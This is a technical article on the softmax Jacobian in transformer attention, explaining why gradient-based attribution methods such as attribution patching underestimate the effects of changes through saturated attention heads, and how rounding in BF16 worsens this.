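# The softmax Jacobian and gradient attribution through saturated attention

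## Attention heads, patching and gradient estimates of importance

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network contributed to one of its outputs. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, a part can be an attention head, a neuron or the connection between two components, and one run of a large model contains billions of them. An experimenter can measure a part's contribution directly by changing it and running the model again. Gradient methods avoid these reruns by using one backward pass to compute the derivative of the output with respect to every part, then estimating the effect of each change from these derivatives. The estimates are often good but tend to go wrong at the softmax, the function inside every attention head that turns a list of scores into proportions.

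### One attention head, step by step

A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. A final matrix converts the stream into logits, one number for each possible next token.

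An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the following computation. For one head at one position, let $x$ be the stream vector at that position and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the stream vectors at the positions the head can attend to.

1. The head forms a query $q = W_Q x$ and, for every position $j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$.
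2. The attention score of position $j$ is the scaled dot product $a_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the head's queries and keys.
3. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, $s_j = e^{a_j} / \sum_i e^{a_i}$, which are positive and sum to one.
4. The head averages the values with these weights, $r = \sum_j s_j v_j$, and adds $W_O r$ to the residual stream at its own position.

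In a model that predicts the next token, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero.

Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products of queries and keys by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely small. If the components of $q$ and $k_j$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With $d_k = 64$, as in the original model, a typical unscaled score would be about 8 in size. The scaling only corrects for dimension, so a trained head can still produce one score far above the rest. For example, scores of 6, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.995, 0.0025 and 0.0025. Such a head is saturated, which means that one weight is close to one and small changes in the scores barely change any of the weights.

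Vaswani and colleagues wrote the layer's output as one large matrix applied to the stacked results of all heads. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the layer is a sum of independent heads, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed.

### Two routes into a head

An earlier component can affect a later head through the values or through the queries and keys. On the value route, which Elhage and colleagues call V-composition, the component changes $v_j$ and so changes what information the head moves. If the attention weights stay fixed, the head's output is linear in the values, so doubling the change in $v_j$ doubles its effect. On the query-key route, which they call Q- and K-composition, the component changes $q$ or some $k_j$. This changes the scores and, through the softmax, the weights, which determine where the head takes its information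 from. To isolate the value route, they recorded all attention weights in one run and forced the model to reuse them in later runs.

Important computations depend on the query-key route. Induction heads continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying whatever followed it. To do this, they rely on a head in an earlier layer that writes each token's predecessor into the keys. This is called K-composition, and it was the only significant kind of composition in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. Larger models combine the query-key and value routes. Nanda's post *Attribution Patching* studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification. In the middle of that computation, an S-Inhibition head receives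 information about the repeated name through its values. It then changes the queries of later "name mover" heads so that they attend to the name that is not repeated. An attribution method that mishandles the softmax can therefore miss this head's importance even if it treats every value correctly.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one activation in a run of the model with its value from another prompt, lets the rest of the run proceed, and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both prompts have the same language and grammar and are completed by a location, so patching between them reveals only components that process the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead show where the model stores the language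 of the prompt. Patching therefore detects only components that behave differently on the two prompts.

The clean prompt shows the behaviour of interest, and the noise prompt (many papers say "corrupted") supplies the replacement activations. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of patching a component, or node, $n$ as

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big).$$

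Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $n(x)$ is the node's activation on prompt $x$, "do" marks the overwriting, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a metric that reduces the logits to one number. A common metric is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Nanda advises against using probabilities because they are exponential in the logits, so a patch that recovers half of the logit difference can appear to have almost no effect.

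One can also patch in the other direction, from clean to noise. Overwriting a clean run with noise activations ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and restoring clean activations in a noise run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. If the output requires both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, while denoising only one restores nothing. If either A or B is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, while noising only one does not break it. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. When an experimenter disables a name mover head in GPT-2 small, backup heads partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the disabled head looked less than a third as important as it was.

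Researchers use patching as the standard for judging gradient estimates, but it has limits of its own. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, asked whether an effect measured at one site still holds once another component has changed. In 171 of 185 runs of three language models, the interaction they predicted between two sites was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together as when they patched one at a time. The interaction was small on one link they tested directly, from an S-Inhibition head to a name mover. Changing the first head altered the second one's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. Because single patches reveal little about such interactions, even a gradient estimate that matched single-site patching perfectly would not show whether the interactions on other links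 are as small.

Patching is hard to scale because every patch needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each token position as a node. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied smaller models, with two to four billion parameters, using 1,000 examples per task. These models have at least 229,376 neurons, so patching each neuron on each example, even without separating token positions, would take more than 229 million runs for one task. They used gradient estimates instead.

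### Attribution patching

Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all of these effects together. Write $f(z)$ for the metric when the model runs on the clean prompt with node $n$ set to the value $z$. Activation patching computes $f(z^{\text{noise}}) - f(z^{\text{clean}})$ exactly. With $\delta = z^{\text{noise}} - z^{\text{clean}}$, a Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

$$f(z^{\text{noise}}) - f(z^{\text{clean}}) = \delta^\top \nabla f(z^{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \dots,$$

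where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}}))}{\partial n}.$$

The estimate is the change in the activation multiplied by the slope of the metric at the clean value. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass from the metric on the clean run gives the slopes for every node, because backpropagation computes them all on its way to the first layer. The rest is multiplying and adding stored numbers. Nanda counts a backward pass as roughly two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as many.

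Nanda worked on the technique at Anthropic in February and March 2022, after the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. Nanda later wrote it up in the post. There, Nanda patches clean activations into a noise run and therefore computes gradients on the noise prompt, but the method is otherwise the same. Kramár and colleagues also credit the underlying Taylor expansion to Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017).

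The estimates add up within a layer. A head's attribution is the sum of its attributions at each position, and an attention layer's is the sum over its heads. They don't add up across layers, because later activations depend on earlier ones. The choice of metric can also make the estimates useless. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that KL divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at its minimum of zero on the clean run when it is measured from the model's own clean output. Its gradient there is therefore zero, and so is every estimate.

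Nanda recommended the method for generating hypotheses rather than confirming them, and Kramár and colleagues use it that way. They rank the nodes by the absolute value of the estimate, then do the actual patching from the top of the list. This identifies false positives with a few extra runs. It is much less effective at finding false negatives, components with a large true effect but a small estimated one, because they may be millions of places down the list.

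### Extending the estimate to edges

Knowing which components matter does not tell an experimenter how they are connected. An edge runs from the output of an early component to the input of a later one, and patching an edge changes what the later component receives from the early one while all other inputs stay as they were. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of components, so exact patching becomes even less affordable. Nanda's post extends the linear estimate to this case. If $e$ is the early component's output and $u$ the later component's input, the estimate is

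$$\big(e^{\text{noise}} - e^{\text{clean}}\big)^\top \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u}.$$

The input $u$ is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote to the residual stream. The derivative with respect to any one summand therefore equals the derivative with respect to $u$, so one backward pass is still enough for all edges. A head has one such input each for its queries, keys and values, so the estimate can separate the two routes.

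Syed and colleagues used this to build a search procedure called edge attribution patching. It scores every edge, sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores, and keeps the top $k$ as the circuit, the subnetwork responsible for a behaviour. They tested it on three tasks whose circuits were already known. On two of them, it recovered the circuit better than ACDC, an automated search that relies on real patching. One version of ACDC did better on the third.

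The individual scores were much less impressive. On a task of completing Python documentation in a small model, they correlated only weakly with true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved an outlying edge from its clean value to its corrupted value, the metric followed a concave curve, and the tangent at the starting point overshot it. So the method can rank edges usefully even when its estimates of their effects are poor. Overestimates are also less harmful than underestimates, since actually patching the edge exposes them.

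Different gradient approximations can identify different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani ran two gradient-based methods on the same tasks and compared the resulting sets of heads and MLP layers by their Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The circuits that the two methods found for one task had an index of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks.

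### Gradient times input

An older and simpler attribution needs no second prompt. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define gradient times input as

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

for an input feature $x_i$ and output $S$. This is the first-order estimate with zero as the baseline: it approximates $S(x) - S(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$, the output lost by removing the feature. (The sign is opposite to that of a patching effect, which subtracts the original output from the changed one.) *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) makes the relation exact. Actually setting the feature to zero yields the first-order term plus all the higher-order terms in that feature alone, and gradient times input keeps only the first-order term.

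The multiplication matters because a gradient alone measures sensitivity, not contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments whose total future value is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The second investment is always more important by gradient. But with 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second, gradient times input is 1,050 for the first and 100 for the second.

The same product can be applied to quantities inside the model. Nanda multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the metric with respect to that weight, which approximates the effect of setting the weight to zero. Nanda finds that this quickly identifies important heads from a single prompt. Without the control that a noise prompt provides, however, the scores also flag heads that help predict that a name comes next, regardless of which name.

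In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) noted that the sigmoid and tanh gates of recurrent networks have near-zero gradients at high or low inputs, even when those inputs matter a great deal.

### Where the straight line fails

All of these estimates replace a curve with its tangent at one point, which is often a poor approximation for the softmax. When a single score changes and the others stay fixed, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. In the earlier example with scores 6, 0 and 0, suppose the output is the first attention weight, 0.995. A patch that lowers the first score to 0 reduces that weight to one third, a fall of 0.66. But the slope at the starting point is only about 0.005 per unit of score, so the linear estimate over six units predicts a fall of 0.03. Nanda expected this kind of problem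 in circuits with a few crucial attention weights very close to zero or one. Kramár and colleagues found signs of it in Pythia-12B, an open language model. Many of the components with large true effects and low estimated ranks were queries and keys whose patches changed attention strongly. In Nanda's test on GPT-2 small, estimates for queries and keys followed the true patching effects well, so the failure depends on the model, the head and the pair of prompts.

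## Computing the derivative of softmax

The attention weights of one query share a denominator, so changing one attention score changes all the weights. The derivative of softmax is therefore a matrix, with one entry for every pair of positions. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this matrix, the softmax Jacobian, whenever it passes from a head's attention weights back to its queries and keys.

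### The derivative for each pair of positions

Write $Z = \sum_i e^{a_i}$, so that $s_j = e^{a_j}/Z$. The score $a_j$ appears in the numerator of its own weight and also in $Z$. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_j} = \frac{e^{a_j} Z - e^{a_j} e^{a_j}}{Z^2} = s_j(1 - s_j).$$

The weight of any other position $k$ contains $a_j$ only through $Z$, so

$$\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j} = -\frac{e^{a_k} e^{a_j}}{Z^2} = -s_k s_j.$$

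Raising one score increases the weight of its position and takes weight from all the others, in proportion to what each of them has. In matrix form, with $\mathrm{diag}(s)$ for the matrix that has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere,

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(s) - s s^\top.$$

The formula contains the weights but not the scores, so a head's recorded attention pattern is enough to compute its softmax Jacobian, without the queries or keys.

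### What the matrix means for attribution

Each row of $J$ sums to zero, because $s_j - s_j \sum_k s_k = 0$. This reflects that adding the same constant to all scores leaves the weights unchanged, since it multiplies the numerator and denominator of every weight by the same factor. For example, if an earlier component adds the same vector to every key, all the scores of a query move by the same amount and the weights stay the same. A gradient estimate correctly gives an effect of exactly zero here, however large the added vector is.

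$J$ is also a covariance matrix. Draw one position at random, with the attention weights as probabilities, and record the draw as a vector with a 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The variance of entry $j$ is $s_j(1-s_j)$, and the covariance of entries $j$ and $k$ is $-s_j s_k$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this to show that $v^\top J v$ is the variance of $v$ under the weights $s$, for any vector $v$. The same algebra covers two different vectors. If a patch changes the scores by $\delta$, and $g$ holds the weight gradients (the derivatives of the output metric with respect to the attention weights), then the first-order effect through the softmax is

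$$g^\top J \delta = \mathrm{Cov}_s(g, \delta).$$

So the estimate is large only if the scores rise at positions where extra weight would raise the metric and the attention is spread out enough for the two to vary together. When almost all the weight is on one position, the random draw nearly always picks that position, so every covariance is close to zero.

The largest eigenvalue of $J$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and it never exceeds 1/2. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) gives a short proof using Gershgorin's theorem. For each eigenvalue of a matrix, the theorem guarantees a row whose diagonal entry differs from the eigenvalue by at most the sum of the absolute values of the row's other entries. In row $i$ of $J$, the diagonal entry and that sum are both $s_i(1-s_i)$. Every eigenvalue therefore lies between 0 and $2s_i(1-s_i)$ for some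 $i$, and $2s_i(1-s_i)$ is at most 1/2.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the bound of 1/2 cannot be improved. Many earlier analyses had assumed a value of 1. With only two positions, the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue equals 1/2 when the weights are equal. With more positions, it approaches 1/2 as two tied positions take all the weight, but never reaches it because softmax never outputs an exact zero. For two scores of 0 and eight of −20, Nair computed that a small change in the scores can change the weights by 0.49999995 times as much.

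A head is thus most sensitive when it splits its weight equally between two positions, and even then the weights move by at most half as much as the scores. Gershgorin's theorem also implies that if one weight is $1 - \varepsilon$, no eigenvalue exceeds $2\varepsilon$, so a saturated head responds only weakly to any combination of small score changes.

### From attention weights to attention scores

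Let $g_k = \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial s_k$ be the weight gradient of position $k$. The head's output before its final matrix is $r = \sum_k s_k v_k$, so $g_k = u \cdot v_k$, where $u$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to $r$. The chain rule then gives the score gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j} = g_j s_j (1 - s_j) - \sum_{k \neq j} g_k s_k s_j = s_j \Big( g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k \Big).$$

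The sum in the last bracket is the weighted mean of $g$, written $\bar g$ below. A score matters to first order only if its position has weight and the effect of its value differs from the average effect. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same formula for a training loss and compares the bracket to an "advantage", the reinforcement learning term for how much better one option is than the average.

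For weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with weight gradients of 2, 1 and −5, the weighted mean gradient is $1.2 + 0.3 - 0.5 = 1$, and the score gradients are 0.6, 0 and −0.6. The second position has 30% of the attention and a positive weight gradient, but its score gradient is zero because its weight gradient equals the mean. The third position has only 10% of the attention, but its score gradient has the same magnitude as the first position's.

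The three score gradients in this example add up to zero, as they do for every head. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) points out that a gradient step can therefore raise some of a query's scores only by lowering others. An attribution that sums the raw score gradients is also uninformative, because it is always zero. An experimenter has to multiply each gradient by the change in its score before adding them up.

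Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, rewrite the score gradient as a sum of comparisons between pairs of positions:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k).$$

If one weight is close to one, every pair of positions includes at least one with hardly any weight, so every product $s_j s_k$ is tiny. If two positions share the attention and have the same effect on the output, their product is large but the difference between their effects is zero. In both cases, the gradient can be near zero for a score that matters when a patch changes it a lot.

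### On to queries and keys

Each score is $a_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, so its derivative with respect to the query is $k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, and with respect to the key it is $q/\sqrt{d_k}$. As Agarwal and colleagues show, this leads to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_j s_j (g_j - \bar g)\, k_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, s_j (g_j - \bar g)\, q.$$

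The second formula is for a single query. When several queries attend to position $j$, which is the usual case, their contributions add up.

A query affects the head's output only by changing how the head weights the values. *Echo* (2026) writes the derivative of the output with respect to the query as $\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} V^\top J K$, where the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values. This is the covariance between values and keys under the attention weights, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. It is zero when one position has all the attention weight, whatever the keys and values are.

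The gradient with respect to a value, $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial v_j = s_j u$, has no such factor, so a saturated head passes nearly the whole gradient to the value it attends to and almost none to its query and keys. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, measured this imbalance in image transformers because it weakened their gradient-based attacks. In the first six layers of five classification models, a head's gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than its gradient through the values, with median ratios between 0.027 and 0.066. They took these medians on one image, and saturation is only one possible cause, since similar values or attention spread thinly over many positions would also make the ratio small.

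Software computes all of this without building a Jacobian for each query. *FlashAttention* (2022), a widely used algorithm for exact attention, applies the score-gradient formula directly in its backward pass. Since $g_k = u \cdot v_k$, the weighted mean equals $u \cdot r$, the dot product of the incoming gradient and the head's output, so it doesn't need a sum over positions. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) uses this form. The tiny gradients from a saturated head are therefore the correct derivatives, apart from rounding.

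### The standard example

Later sections compare methods using the previous section's example, which has scores of 6, 0 and 0. Its output is the first attention weight, so $g = (1, 0, 0)$, and the patch lowers the first score to 0.

To four decimals, the weights are 0.9951, 0.0025 and 0.0025, and the Jacobian is

$$J_{(6,0,0)} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.00491 & -0.00245 & -0.00245 \\ -0.00245 & 0.00246 & -0.00001 \\ -0.00245 & -0.00001 & 0.00246 \end{pmatrix}.$$

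After the patch all three scores are equal, each weight is 1/3, and the Jacobian is

$$J_{(0,0,0)} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.222 & -0.111 & -0.111 \\ -0.111 & 0.222 & -0.111 \\ -0.111 & -0.111 & 0.222 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is 45 times larger after the patch. The largest eigenvalue grows by the same factor, from 0.0074 to 0.333. With $g = (1, 0, 0)$, the score gradients are the first column of the Jacobian. Multiplying the first entry by the score change of −6 gives a linear estimate of −0.029, whereas the true change is −0.662.

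The next table shows what happens for other gaps between the first score and the two zeros.

| Score gap | First weight | Derivative with respect to its own score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3333 | 0.2222 |
| 2 | 0.7870 | 0.1676 |
| 4 | 0.9647 | 0.0341 |
| 6 | 0.9951 | 0.0049 |
| 8 | 0.9993 | 0.00067 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.000091 |

The derivative first rises slightly, to a peak of 0.25 where the first weight is one half (a gap of about 0.69). After that it falls, and at large gaps each further unit divides it by about $e \approx 2.72$. Yoshihara (2026), in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, gives the general bound. If the largest of $T$ scores exceeds all the others by a gap $\Delta$, then

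$$1 - s_1 \le (T - 1)\, e^{-\Delta}.$$

Every entry of $J$ has absolute value at most $1 - s_1$, so the matrix shrinks exponentially as the gap grows.

Because of the factor $T - 1$, the top position's weight depends on the context length as well as the score gap. In a context of 1,000 tokens where all the other scores are equal, a gap of 6 gives the top position a weight of only 0.29, so the head is far from saturated. A weight of 0.995 takes a gap of about 12.2. The attention weight is therefore a better sign of saturation than the score.

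### Why transformers divide scores by the square root of the dimension

Vaswani and colleagues scaled the scores to keep heads out of this flat region. They suspected that vanishing gradients explained the results of an earlier experiment, which compared unscaled dot-product attention with additive attention, which computes scores with a small network. The two performed about equally well when $d_k$ was small, but dot-product attention performed worse when $d_k$ was large.

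*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves the variance result behind the scaling factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. Under the assumptions given earlier, each product $q_i k_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the cross terms between different components average to zero. The variance of the dot product is therefore $d_k$, and dividing the dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings its variance back to 1.

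Scaling the scores makes the softmax derivative much larger. With $d_k = 64$ and two random keys, the unscaled scores differ by about 9 on average, and at that gap the derivative of either weight with respect to its own score is about 0.00012. With scaling, the average gap is about 1.1 and the derivative is about 0.18. Scaling also multiplies the gradients of the query and keys by 1/8, but this reduction is small compared with the 1,500-fold increase in the softmax derivative.

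Too much scaling also makes every entry of the Jacobian small. *u-μP* (2024) reports that dividing by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$ makes attention nearly uniform at the start of training. When attention is nearly uniform over $n$ positions, each diagonal entry of the Jacobian is about $1/n$.

Scaling corrects only for dimension, as *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention* (2023) also notes. Training can enlarge the scores in other ways. Lovisotto and colleagues used the largest singular value of the combined query-key matrix to measure how strongly the matrix can amplify its inputs. In the first layer, this value was 0.80 in a randomly initialized model, 61 in the trained image transformer ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, a trained model of the same size.

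Training may also favour concentrated attention. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) studies a simplified attention block, a trainable matrix multiplied by the softmax of a trainable vector, and finds that continuous-time gradient descent drives the softmax weights towards a few positions. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop that would do the same in a full head. A query attends more to values that are useful to it, and training then adapts those values to the queries that use them most, which makes them more useful still. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a model that predicts entries in tables. Its developers normalized queries and keys to stabilize training, but learned scale factors kept growing until the developers removed them. They suggest that some heads may benefit from concentrating on a few relevant rows, which would make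 the scales grow even in stable runs. Anyone attributing a trained model's behaviour should therefore expect to find saturated heads, despite the scaling.

### Attempts to keep the gradient alive in training

Small softmax gradients also slow learning, so much of the work on them aims to improve training. Wang (2025), in *Attention Saturation and Gradient Suppression at Inflection Layers*, looked for layers of BERT where attention is concentrated and gradients drop steeply, and added small trainable modules there for fine-tuning. Yoshihara trained GPT-2 small under five combinations of constraints on its weight matrices. Both runs that let the singular values of the attention matrices grow freely became unstable. Yoshihara suggests that saturation caused the instability but did not measure the scores or the concentration of attention, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

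Other researchers change the function itself. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adjust Softmax*, multiply each attention weight by its score, so the head uses $a_j s_j$ in place of $s_j$. The derivative with respect to the position's own score becomes

$$s_j + a_j s_j (1 - s_j),$$

and the first term survives when $s_j$ is close to one. For the scores (6, 0, 0), it raises the derivative at the first position from 0.005 to 1.02.

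In most of their experiments, however, they used a normalized version, which multiplies $s_j$ by

$$\frac{a_j - \min(a_{\min}, 0)}{\max(0, a_{\max}) - \min(a_{\min}, 0)}.$$

Whenever the top score is positive, this factor equals 1 at the top position and stays at 1 as the score changes. The derivative there is still $s_j(1 - s_j)$, unless the code treats the largest and smallest scores as constants in the backward pass. Zheng and colleagues trained models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and found small, consistent improvements in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. With a common position encoding, for example, perplexity on a dataset of books fell from 38.29 to 37.57 at a length of 512 tokens. Stronger gradients may not be the reason for these improvements, since the normalized version also changes how a head distributes its attention in the forward pass.

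*LASER* (2024) keeps the softmax weights but uses them to average exponentials of the values, then takes the logarithm. For one component of the values, the output is $\log \sum_j s_j e^{v_j}$, and its derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $\mathrm{softmax}(a + v)_j - s_j$. This can be large in a saturated head if another position has a large value. With scores (6, 0, 0) and values (0, 6, 0), the derivative with respect to the first score is −0.50, compared with −0.015 in ordinary attention. With the same scores and values (1, 0, 0), it is 0.003.

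These functions help only in models trained with them. An experimenter explaining an existing model must keep its forward pass and can change only the backward pass, for instance by raising the softmax temperature there.

### When rounding makes the derivative exactly zero

In exact arithmetic the derivative of softmax is never zero, but on a computer it can be. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, describe as having the range of ordinary 32-bit numbers (FP32) but only 7 bits for the fraction. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are $2^{-8} \approx 0.0039$ apart. A weight rounds to exactly 1 if it is within half that distance of 1, which means $1 - s_1 \le 2^{-9} \approx 0.002$. For a format with $f$ fraction bits, the condition is

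$$1 - s_1 \le 2^{-(f+2)}.$$

The table gives the score gap at which this happens when all the other scores are equal.

| Format | Fraction bits | Weight rounds to 1 when $1 - s_1$ is at most | Gap with 3 positions | Gap with 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.00195 | 6.9 | 13.1 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00024 | 9.0 | 15.2 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000003 | 18.0 | 24.2 |

In BF16, the first weight in the standard example rounds to 0.9961, the largest value below 1. The derivative computed from this rounded weight is 0.0039, about a fifth too small. With a gap of 8, the weight rounds to 1, so the computed value of $s_1(1 - s_1)$ is exactly zero.

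BF16 can represent very small numbers, so the small weights stay nonzero. For $g = (1, 0, 0)$ and a gap of 8, the computed score gradients are therefore 0, −0.00034 and −0.00034. They no longer sum to zero, so summing each query's score gradients tests for this error with little computation.

Rounding can reverse the sign of a score gradient. Suppose the weight gradients are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the first score gradient should be about +0.00034. If the code stores the first weight as 1 but computes the weighted mean in FP32, the mean is 1.00034 instead of 0.99966, and the computed gradient is −0.00034. If the code also rounds the mean to BF16, the gradient is zero.

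Rounding can also corrupt the weighted mean. GPT-2 models trained with FlashAttention in BF16 suddenly diverged after several thousand steps, and Qiu and Yao traced the problem to the shortcut $\bar g = u \cdot r$, which uses the rounded output of the head. Computing that output in FP32 made training stable again. When several positions tied for the highest score, the rounding errors mostly had the same sign, so they accumulated instead of cancelling. An error in $\bar g$ shifts each position's score gradient in proportion to that position's weight. In a saturated head, the true gradient of the top score is the small difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a modest rounding error can exceed it.

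Running the attention computation in FP32 avoids most of these errors. So does the pairwise formula from Edin and colleagues, which uses the small weights directly instead of subtracting a weight from 1. BF16 stores the small weights to within half a percent.

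## Choosing between attention weights and attention scores

An analyst attributing an output through an attention head must first choose between the attention weights that come out of the softmax and the attention scores that go into it. A weight attribution estimates how the output would change if the head read more or less from a position, while a score attribution estimates how it would change if that position matched the query better or worse. In a saturated head, the two attributions can differ greatly. The first position in the standard example has a weight gradient of 1 and a score gradient of 0.005.

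### Changing one weight or one score

If we halve the first weight in the standard example, from 0.995 to 0.498, and leave the other two alone, the weights add up to 0.502. A softmax always produces weights that sum to one, so no query and keys could produce these weights. The gradient with respect to a single weight describes a small step towards such impossible weights.

A change to one score moves all the weights together. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses such a change to suppress attention sinks, positions that attract a disproportionate share of the attention. Adding $\log \eta$ to the score of position $j$ multiplies its weight by $\eta$ and then rescales all the weights to sum to one, so the new weight is

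$$\frac{\eta s_j}{1 - s_j + \eta s_j}.$$

With $\eta = 1/2$, the first weight in the standard example falls only from 0.995 to 0.990, because it is still about 200 times larger than either of the others. With $\eta = 0$, which corresponds to a score of minus infinity, the first weight becomes 0 and the other two rise to 0.5 each.

Some interventions on weights keep their sum at one, such as exchanging two weights after the softmax, which *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* (2026) compares with deleting a score before it. Whether the final weights sum to one also depends on the architecture. The model in *Warranted Attention* (2026) multiplies each weight by a gate after the softmax and does not renormalize, so one position's contribution can shrink without any other growing.

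Renormalizing the remaining attention weights to sum to one can change an experiment's result. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) estimates how many top-ranked tokens a language model's attention must keep for its prediction loss to stay within 5% or 10% of the original. When tokens were ranked by attention weight, renormalizing lowered this number in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. When they were ranked by contribution, it raised the number for Mistral from 9 to 11 at the 10% tolerance.

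### The offset problem

The usual weight attribution is $s_j g_j$, the weight times its gradient. Adding a constant $c$ to every $g_j$ changes this attribution by $c s_j$. The score gradient $s_j(g_j - \bar g)$ stays the same, because the weighted mean $\bar g$ also rises by $c$.

In the standard example, $g = (1, 0, 0)$ gives weight attributions of 0.995, 0 and 0. With $g = (11, 10, 10)$ they are 10.946, 0.025 and 0.025. The score gradients are 0.0049, −0.0025 and −0.0025 in both cases. The two versions of the example also respond identically to any change in the scores, since such a change only moves weight between positions. If the weights change by $\Delta s_j$, these changes sum to zero and

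$$\sum_j (g_j + c)\,\Delta s_j = \sum_j g_j\,\Delta s_j.$$

The patch that lowers the first score to 0 changes the weights by −0.662, 0.331 and 0.331, and the output falls by 0.662 with either $g$.

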